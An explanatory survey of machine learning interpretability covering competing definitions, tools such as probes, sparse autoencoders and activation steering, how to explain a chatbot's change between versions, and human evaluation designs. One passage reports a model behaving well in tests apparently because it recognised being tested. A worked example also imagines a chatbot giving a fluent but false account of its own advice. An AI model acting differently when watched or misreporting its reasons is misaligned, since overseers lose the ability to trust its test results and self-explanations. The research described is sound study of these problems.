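# Interpretability of machine learning models: what it means, how explanations are tested, and how to explain a chatbot's change between versions

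## Models, explanations and updates: the background

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine learning model does what it does. Such a model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Its makers can therefore know exactly how they trained it and still not know why it gives a particular answer. An explanation is any proposed account of the reason, such as a list of the words in the question that mattered most, a rule, a sentence in plain English, or a pointer to something inside the model. Researchers disagree about what an explanation has to achieve and how to test it.

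Interpretability research predates chatbots, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces how its aims have shifted. Much early work used models simple enough for a person to read directly, such as decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) and linear models (weighted sums). Large neural networks cannot be read this way, and as they spread, researchers increasingly asked, "Why did my model make this particular decision?" More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tried to find the internal mechanisms a network uses to solve a whole class of problems.

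A chatbot user can ask why it gave a particular answer and why it answers differently from last month. Suppose a user writes that he has had mild chest pain since the morning. In March the chatbot urges him to call an ambulance, but in April it suggests that he rest and see whether the pain passes. The first question is about the April answer alone, and the second is about the difference between two versions of the chatbot. A version is one state of the deployed system, including everything that goes into producing its answers.

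Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that asking the first question twice, once for each version, does not answer the second. In the chest-pain case, an explanation of the April answer might identify the word "mild" as decisive. Even if that is true, nobody can tell from the April version alone whether "mild" weighed just as heavily in March, when the advice was different. Ciaperoni and colleagues call this problem explanatory underdetermination. An explanation of the April answer can also omit the cause of the change. If the March version reacted strongly to "chest pain" and the April version hardly reacts to it, the answer changed because that reaction weakened, and a list of what drives the April answer will leave this out.

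Explaining both versions and subtracting one explanation from the other solves part of this problem. The subtraction would show "mild" gaining weight and "chest pain" losing it. But it would also return every other difference between the two versions, including many that may have nothing to do with the ambulance. It would not show which of the developer's changes caused the difference, or whether undoing that difference would restore the old advice. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore want a comparative explanation that explains the change itself, taking into account both versions and whatever the developer did between them. Their case is much stronger against explaining April alone than against subtraction, which they accept as the simplest form of comparative explanation if someone then tests the result. Either way, we need some idea of what a developer can do between March and April.

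### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a new set of numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's numbers. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, but the activations vary with the input. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same version can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the chatbot has changed.

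Training sets the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but which developers have not yet shaped into an assistant. Because pre-training is so expensive, developers try to keep a model current without repeating it.

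Most of what a user would recognise as a chatbot's manner depends on post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on ideal responses that people or existing models have written. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the company rates them using reward signals, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

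A reward signal is a score that may come from human preference or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check of whether the answer is right. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answer, and it stresses that the relative weights of these signals shape the result. Suppose, for example, that a developer multiplies scores for correctness and popularity by their weights and adds the results. Answer A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for popularity; answer B scores 0.6 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A wins by 0.80 to 0.68. With weights of 0.5 each, B wins by 0.80 to 0.65, so training pushes the model towards B instead, even though neither answer's scores have changed.

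The advice about chest pain comes from examples and scores, many of them about other subjects, and no one has to write a rule for it.

The developer then builds a system around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The system prompt is a part of the system that requires no training. It is text that the developer places before the user's message and that the model processes along with it. For example, the system prompt for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality began, "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human," according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how a reward for that personality led the company's models to use goblin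 metaphors often. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 to curb GPT-4o's excessive flattery, before it restored the earlier model.

### What an update can alter

An update can change any of these parts except, in practice, the original pre-training, and it tends to change several at once. OpenAI says its main ChatGPT updates consist of new post-training, often with many minor adjustments that its staff test separately and then combine into one model. A shift in behaviour after such an update therefore has many possible causes, some of which may matter only in combination.

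*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into model, system and surface layers. The table below follows that list and adds an invented example for the chest-pain case in the right-hand column.

| Layer | What can change | How the advice could shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Weights, through new post-training or distillation (training on another model's outputs) | New examples or rewards favour reassuring answers |
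| Model | Quantization: storing the weights at lower numerical precision | Small rounding errors tip a close choice between two answers |
| System | System prompt | A new line asks for a calmer tone |
| System | Classifiers that screen messages and answers | A filter swaps the advice for a stock refusal |
| System | Retrieval and tools | The system looks up a different medical page |
| System | Routing between models | The question goes to a smaller model |
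| System | Inference budget | The model produces less intermediate reasoning before it answers |
| System | Tokenizer | The same message reaches the model in different pieces |
| Surface | Chatbot or programming interface | The app and the interface for developers give different advice on the same day |
| Surface | Model substitution within a session | Another model takes over halfway through the conversation |

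An explanation based only on the weights can account for the first two rows. For the other rows, the April model may have exactly the same weights as the March model.

A model's name is a poor guide to which version is in use. A label such as "GPT-5" covers a product line, while a snapshot identifier is meant to pick out one fixed model. Many providers also offer aliases, which are stable names that they redirect to newer models. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it moved the service behind it through several versions. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an apparent case that users of the chat interface could have noticed only by asking the model about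 itself.

### Black-box and white-box access

How much an investigator can find out about a model depends on her access to it. With black-box access, she can only choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to the weights, the activations and the gradients (measures of how much a result would change if a given number inside the network changed slightly), along with the ability to fine-tune the model. Some access falls between the two, for instance when a provider reveals token probabilities but nothing deeper. The paper adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the findings of internal tests. Outside-the-box access matters more for explaining a change between versions than for explaining a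 single answer, because the developer's files are more likely than the weights to show what was altered.

Developers can have all of this for their own systems. Outsiders have white-box access to open-weight models, which anyone may download, but they see only the outputs of most leading commercial chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall left weight changes, system prompts and routing out of their measurements because they could not observe them from outside. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so the systems most prone to unannounced change are largely those whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

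Black-box access also hides which part of the system produced a result. An outsider who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it came from a filter or from the model behind it, a limitation that Casper and colleagues emphasise. Its one advantage is that queries go to the whole system, so, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. An investigator who has the weights but not the system prompt may be explaining a configuration that no user ever talks to.

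Outputs alone can reveal something about how two versions differ. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that an outsider can give both versions matched prompts, vary the wording or context, and narrow a change down to certain topics or kinds of request, though not to a layer of the network. This works only if the old version is still available or somebody kept its answers. Removing the randomness from sampling does not help if the provider has already replaced the model.

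### The main tools

Feature attribution scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. The crudest method deletes a word and records how the answer changes, which needs only black-box access. Others, such as Integrated Gradients, add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For the message about mild chest pain, attribution might give "mild" a high score for the advice to rest. "Feature" here means a part of the input, but elsewhere in the field, and in what follows, it means a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept or behaviour. Attribution is not limited to inputs, and *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) distinguishes attribution to inputs, to internal components and to training data.

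A probe is a small classifier, often a simple logistic regression, that takes a model's activations and predicts whether a concept is present. A researcher might record the activations for a thousand messages that describe emergencies and a thousand that do not, then train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new messages, the activations carry information about urgency. This does not show that the model uses that information, because, as Sharkey and colleagues caution, probes detect correlations and not causes.

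Probes also require someone to name the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders start from the network instead. Inspecting individual units does not get far, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each set of activations h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with most of the a's equal to zero.

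Each direction is a candidate feature, and people label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. They might label a direction "medical emergency" if it responds to texts about heart attacks, strokes and choking.

Patching and steering change a model's activations, so they can test whether something inside the model affects its output. Patching copies activations from one run, or one model, into another. If the April model goes back to advising the user to call an ambulance when it writes with the March model's activations copied into a certain layer, that layer carries at least part of the change. Steering pushes the activations h along a chosen direction v, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. Adding a direction that represents urgency might change "rest and wait" to "call now", and a negative α would push the other way.

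An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers according to a written instruction. It could go through ten thousand pairs of March and April answers and mark which answer in each pair recommends urgent care, which would take people weeks. It needs only the chatbot's outputs. But the judge also makes errors, and if its provider updates it between March and April, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

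## Competing definitions of interpretability

Researchers have tried for about a decade to agree on a definition of interpretability, without success. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) still puts the lack of an agreed definition first among the field's failings. The related term "explainability" is also used inconsistently. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of its output in a given case. They tended to use "explainability" more broadly, while many papers treat the two words as synonyms.

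Much of the disagreement is about what has the property. It could belong to a model, to an explanation of the model, or to the relation between a system and the person trying to understand it. Four cases bring out the differences:

- A decision tree with about a thousand nodes sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent. Each node asks a plain question, such as whether the patient is over 60.
- A linear model computes a patient's risk as 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. The three inputs come from another company's software, and nobody at the hospital knows what they measure.
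- A heat map colours the words of the chest-pain message by how much each one supposedly contributed to the chatbot's advice to rest.
- A user asks the chatbot why it advised rest, and it replies fluently that mild pain usually passes. In fact, a new line in the system prompt asking for a calmer tone produced the advice.

### Models that a person can follow

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is any useful information people can extract from a trained model. He describes three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that training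 will settle on a single solution. This has been proved for linear models but not for deep neural networks.

The three-term model is simulatable and algorithmically transparent but not decomposable. Anyone can check that inputs of 4, 1 and 2 give 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, but since nobody knows what x₁ measures, nobody can say what is risky about this patient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, requires a simulatable model to be decomposable as well, which means its inputs must be readily interpretable. By that rule, the three-term model is not simulatable. Lipton's version is more informative here because it separates being able to do the arithmetic from knowing what the numbers represent.

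The tree is harder to classify. A balanced tree with 1,023 nodes has 512 possible end points, but each patient passes through only nine questions. A nurse could check one decision in under a minute without knowing how the tree treats patients in general. Lipton suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one for the size of the whole model and one for the work behind a single prediction. He also acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective, and concluded that neither trees nor linear models are interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses his three notions, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. A depth limit controls the length of each path much better than the size of the tree, since a limit of nine questions would still allow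 all 1,023 nodes.

A decomposable model can also mislead a reader, even when its inputs are clearly labelled and its weights clearly stated. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The heat map and the chatbot's reply are post-hoc explanations, so the tests for transparency do not apply to them. Lipton sees value in such explanations because they work on opaque models without reducing accuracy. People also explain themselves this way, and the process a person uses to make a decision may differ from the one she uses to explain it. He warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may mislead it.

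### Understanding as a relation to a person

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human." Under this definition, interpretability depends on both the system and the person trying to understand it. A decision tree with a thousand nodes might be interpretable to a statistician who has an afternoon to study it, but not to a nurse who has little time.

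Read literally, the definition includes the chatbot's false reply, because the reply is understandable. The definition doesn't require an explanation to be true, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's purpose does. They want explanations so that people can check whether a system's reasoning is sound, and a made-up reason is useless for this.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need an explanation when developers cannot write down everything they want from a system. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty, which engineers can calculate, as they do when estimating a missile's position. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or encode every kind of unfairness in advance. A developer may also optimise the wrong thing, such as a patient's cholesterol without regard to whether the patient will follow the treatment. Their other examples are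 scientific understanding, where nobody can fully specify what would count as knowledge, and conflicts between goals such as privacy and accuracy. Systems that sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions do without explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use.

Lipton describes a model, trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital using the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction correct. An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, since the model predicted the recorded deaths well, but a doctor who could read the model might have noticed.

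Later work has tried to express the relation mathematically. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts from the usual goal of training, which is to find the parameters θ that make a model f's error as small as possible, and adds a condition:

minimise error(f, θ), such that f is interpretable for h.

Here h is the person, or other target, who has to understand the model. The condition is the difficult part, and the paper treats how to define it formally as an open question. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* proposes inference equivariance as an answer. Roughly, a person who translates the inputs into her own terms and reasons from there should reach the same answer as someone who runs the model and translates its output. According to the paper, checking this directly is intractable, so anyone using the definition has to add assumptions.

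Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, also consider the audience, but they separate its needs from accuracy. They define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and judge the result by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is how objectively an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. The opaque linear equation has complete descriptive accuracy but very little relevancy, while the chatbot's false reply fails on descriptive accuracy. These standards also allow for a perfectly accurate explanation of a bad model, which the other definitions tend to miss. The framework suits a biologist studying genes somewhat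 better than an investigator of a chatbot, who usually wants to know about the model rather than the world it learned from.

### What people ask for when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, a definition Miller takes from earlier work. He thinks researchers have relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and his main contribution is an account of what observers want to be told.

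Miller finds that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why P happened, they mean why P happened rather than Q. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, which people often leave unstated. Suppose a user asks why the chatbot advised rest. "Because you called the pain mild" may be a good answer if the foil is calling an ambulance, but it is a poor one if the foil is taking a painkiller, because mild pain would explain advising a painkiller equally well. Contrastive explanations are also easier to give. To explain why a program labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention six legs, while a complete explanation of "beetle" would have to cover every other condition too.

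Heat maps often have no foil, meaning an alternative label to compare with the one being explained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces two essentially identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but it cannot explain why the network chose one label over the other.

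The question of why a chatbot changed between March and April is contrastive because it compares two versions. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between one object at two times. The last kind of question is why an object has property P at one time and property Q at another. The March and April versions can be treated as one chatbot at two times or as two different objects, and the choice is partly a matter of taste. Either way, a contrastive question makes most sense when the fact and the foil have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out.

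People also expect explanations to be selected and social. They want one or two causes out of a possibly endless number, suited to what they already believe. A printout of all thousand nodes is therefore a poor explanation, even though every line is true. Miller writes that if a designer's goal is to make people trust a system, a convincing explanation could sometimes serve better than the true cause. But he distinguishes explanation from justification, which is an account of why a decision was good. The chatbot's remark that mild pain usually passes attempts to justify its answer, and could be true of most patients even if it had nothing to do with why the chatbot gave that answer.

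### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should always distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The chatbot's reply is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake the accompanying explanation for the model's real reason.

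Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary heat map that helps its users even though it is unfaithful, meaning that its highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The map highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance is not evidence of faithfulness. Neither is users' opinion of an explanation, since anyone who could judge its faithfulness by looking would already understand the model.

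Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of faithfulness, only tests that depend on unstated assumptions. One is that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is untrue of software in general, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and get the same result. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

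An account of a model can be faithful without being interpretable. A printout of all the weights in a neural network would be completely faithful, but it would not help anyone understand the network.

### Mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability tries to give an account of a model that is both faithful and readable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes it as the ability to analyse a model's computations in terms of basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits. A circuit is a group of connected components inside the network that perform some task together. In the most ambitious work, researchers try to reverse engineer the algorithm that training produced, as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. The paper defines interpretability more broadly than this. Its definition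 also covers whether people can query the model and whether its developers have released the parameters and code and documented the training, all of which matter a great deal for a commercial chatbot.

Causal abstraction is a more exact standard for a claim about mechanism. Suppose a researcher believes that a chatbot first works out how urgent a message is and then chooses its advice accordingly. She writes this down as a simple model H with one intermediate variable, U, for urgency, and claims that U corresponds to a certain set of activations A in the network N. She then picks a message b about a stubbed toe and a message s about crushing chest pain. If she gives U the value it has for s, H predicts that even the stubbed toe will get the advice to call an ambulance. To check, she patches the activations A from the run on s into the run on b. Her claim requires that

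N(b, with A taken from s) = H(b, with U taken from s)

for every pair of messages in the range she wants to explain. If the two sides agree throughout, H is a causal abstraction of N on those messages. If they agree in 80% of pairs, she has a partial explanation and knows how partial it is.

Even a perfect score does not rule out other explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against moving from "a circuit that produces this behaviour" to "the circuit that produces it", because different circuits can have the same inputs and outputs. The three-term linear model also meets the mechanistic standard easily, because its entire algorithm fits on one line and there is nothing left to reverse-engineer, even though the hospital still does not know what it means.

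### Usefulness as the standard

Some leading researchers now think the field should aim lower. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained that it had turned away from complete reverse engineering and would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete problems chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards safer AI. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them mainly by how well they rebuilt a network's activations from few features. It now thinks it learned little from those scores, because nobody knew what a given level of error implied. It learned more by trying to use the features. For example, it expected classifiers built on a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

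The team's favourite success required understanding only a small part of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, so the original result was falsely reassuring.

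Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn this attitude into a definition. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model inform actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they count an action only if people would not have taken it without those insights. This last condition is hard to meet because simpler methods are often good enough. In a benchmark they cite, prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They grade work by how concretely it specifies the action and how well the benefit has been tested. A closing remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. Still, they do not require every study to be immediately useful, and they describe exploratory work as essential.

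In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team's answer, in effect, is that researchers can follow their curiosity as long as they check regularly that they are making progress. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map is a more serious problem for defining interpretability by usefulness, because the map does improve people's decisions. Orgad and colleagues could reply that their definition requires insight into the model, which the map doesn't give. But then their definition still depends on faithfulness, which has to be tested separately.

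The table applies each standard to the four cases. Some verdicts come from the papers themselves and others follow from their definitions.

| Standard | Property of | Thousand-node tree | Opaque linear model | Heat map | False self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The model | Single path yes, whole tree no | Simulatable but not decomposable | Does not apply | Does not apply |
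| Understandable to a human | System and person together | Depends on the reader and the time available | Fails, as the terms mean nothing | Passes if the reader can follow it | Passes on the wording alone |
| Descriptive accuracy and relevancy | The interpretation and its audience | Accurate, relevance varies | Accurate, hardly relevant | Needs checking | Inaccurate |
| Contrastive explanation | The answer to a person's question | Good if it picks out the decisive node | Names no meaningful cause | Usually lacks a foil | A justification at best |
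| Faithfulness | The explanation | Path is faithful | Equation is faithful | Needs checking | Unfaithful |
| Known mechanism | The account of the model's workings | Passes | Passes | Gives no algorithm | Fails once someone removes the prompt line |
| Actionability | The finding and its use | Passes if someone finds and fixes a bad branch | Little to act on | Only if it guides a tested fix | Fails |

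### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Every standard in the table from descriptive accuracy down can apply to explanations added to an existing model. Rudin thinks adding such explanations is a mistake for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, and that developers should instead build models that need no separate explanation. She believes there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability because it depends on the field. In practice, she writes, an interpretable model is one whose form the developer has constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the field.

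Rudin objects to explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be an equivalent model and nobody would need the original. So every explanation is wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads on the other 10%. Even when the predictions agree, the explanation can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the American data, so a second model could imitate its predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then be told "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black", even though the original model never used race.

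Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, well over half of all questionnaires will contain at least one error. She and her colleagues trained a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

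The rules come from an algorithm that searches for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily complexity is penalized. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The thousand-node tree could never have the lowest score. If each of its 512 end points counts as a rule, complexity alone adds 5.12 to its score, while a model that gave everyone the same answer would score at most 1.01.

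Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from being able to read the models, notice mistakes in the data and correct them. She suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, states the rule more strictly, requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists.

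Critics can challenge her on several points. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers once applied that label to attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each word, but later studies cast doubt on whether those weights reveal the model's reasoning. Murdoch and colleagues think interpretability often conflicts with accuracy in complex settings such as image analysis. Lipton adds that linear models sometimes need heavily processed inputs to approach the accuracy of neural networks, and such inputs make the models harder to understand. Her argument that explanations must be wrong also applies only to those that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower explanation of a chatbot, such as "deleting the word 'mild' changes the advice", can be entirely true even though it covers very little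 of the chatbot's behavior.

The most important objection to applying Rudin's argument to chatbots is that nobody has an interpretable model that can do the same job. Her evidence is strongest for tabular data with meaningful variables, and her rule permits a black box when there is no alternative. For a risk score used in court, her argument is much stronger than her critics'.

### Krishnan's case against the concept

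Maya Krishnan, a philosopher, doubts in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the concept deserves so much attention. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. More importantly, she argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and can often get that without interpreting anything. A bank that fears its loan model discriminates by sex can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. Krishnan thinks researchers overlook solutions of this kind when they treat interpretability as the problem. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and Cambridge, is similarly relaxed about the issue because he thinks models can be useful even when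 the explanations people give for them are wrong.

The best reply to Krishnan is the incompleteness argument. The bank's test works because somebody already suspected discrimination by sex, and it would miss a bias that nobody had thought of. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's condition. Krishnan could fairly answer that a trial with different equipment would expose the problem by showing a drop in accuracy. But the hospital would have to think of running the trial, and would then still need to find out why accuracy had fallen.

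This reply defends interpretability only as a tool for particular jobs, which is less than many of its advocates want. Grote defends roughly this position for medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a system works beyond the setting where its developers built it, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. On this view, a hospital has a strong reason to ask how a model works before moving it to new clinics or asking doctors to overrule it, and a weaker reason if it has already tested the model thoroughly where it will be used.

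## Testing explanations with people

If interpretability is a tool for particular jobs, researchers need to test whether it does them. The most direct test is to give people an explanation and measure what they can now do that they couldn't do before. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability, of which only 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. A keyword search is bound to include papers that never claimed to help people understand a model, and it probably missed some human studies. But even if the true share were ten times higher, more than nine in ten papers would include no human study.

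### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of testing. An application-grounded test uses real users and a real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without an explanation, or do a shortened version of the task if they have little time. The researcher scores them on what the system is meant to help with, such as catching errors, so a good result is strong evidence that the explanation works in that setting but weaker evidence that it works in others. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want these tests to use a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person helps with the same task.

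A human-grounded test uses a simpler task meant to keep the essence of the real one. Lay people can usually do it, and they are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. These tests suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow when they have very little time. On their own, they can't show that an explanation will help doctors make better diagnoses.

A functionally-grounded test involves no people. The researcher chooses a proxy measure, such as the number of rules in a model, and shows that a new method scores better on it. This is evidence of interpretability only if experiments with people have already shown that fewer rules help. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept such tests when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

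The cheaper tests are therefore useful only if their results predict those of the expensive ones, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers still had to demonstrate this. Researchers needed to find out which proxy measures suit which applications, what a simplified task must keep from the real one, and which properties of an explanation a proxy must capture. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and users' performance in the cells. Analysis might show, for example, that a nurse at a bedside and a moderator checking a social media post need similar explanations, because both must decide about a single case quickly. A researcher with a new task could look for similar rows and guess which method would work. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.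 In the meantime, they asked researchers to claim only what their level of test can support.

### Five tasks

Most human studies use one or more of the following five tasks. Each concerns a single model, but researchers could use the same designs to ask about the difference between two versions.

| Task | What the participant sees | What she does | What the researcher scores | Comparison needed |
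|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two explanations of the same output | Picks the better one | How often each explanation wins | An explanation known to be unfaithful |
| Forward simulation | A new input, after studying explained examples | Predicts the model's output | Matches with the model, right or wrong | People who study the same examples without explanations |
| Counterfactual simulation | An input, the model's output, an explanation and an edited input | Predicts the output for the edited input | Matches with the model | The same materials without the explanation |
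| Error detection | A case the model gets wrong, with its prediction and an explanation | Gives her own answer | How far she corrects the mistake | People who see only the prediction, and people with no model |
| Joint decision | A case, the model's recommendation and an explanation | Makes the final decision | Accuracy of the decision | People alone, the model alone, and people who see the recommendation without an explanation |

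### Predicting the model's output

Forward simulation is easy to get wrong, though it seems the most natural test of understanding. In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim first described, the participant sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. Many explanations reveal that output. If a heat map shows that the word "mild" pushed the chatbot strongly towards advising rest, even someone who has learned nothing about how it treats other messages can guess that it advised rest.

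Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to prevent this leakage. Participants first studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the original 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time. They never saw an explanation of an output they had to predict. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them. Otherwise participants could have scored well by working out the correct answers and assuming that the model's outputs were correct.

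They attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. This slightly overstates the effect of the explanations, because participants also saw the same examples and inputs a second time. A separate group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown how much practice alone contributes.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested testing counterfactual simulation by asking people what would have to change in an input to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead gave people an edited input and asked them to predict the model's output, which is easier to do at scale. Participants saw the original input, its correct label, the model's prediction and the edited input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. About half of the edits changed the model's output.

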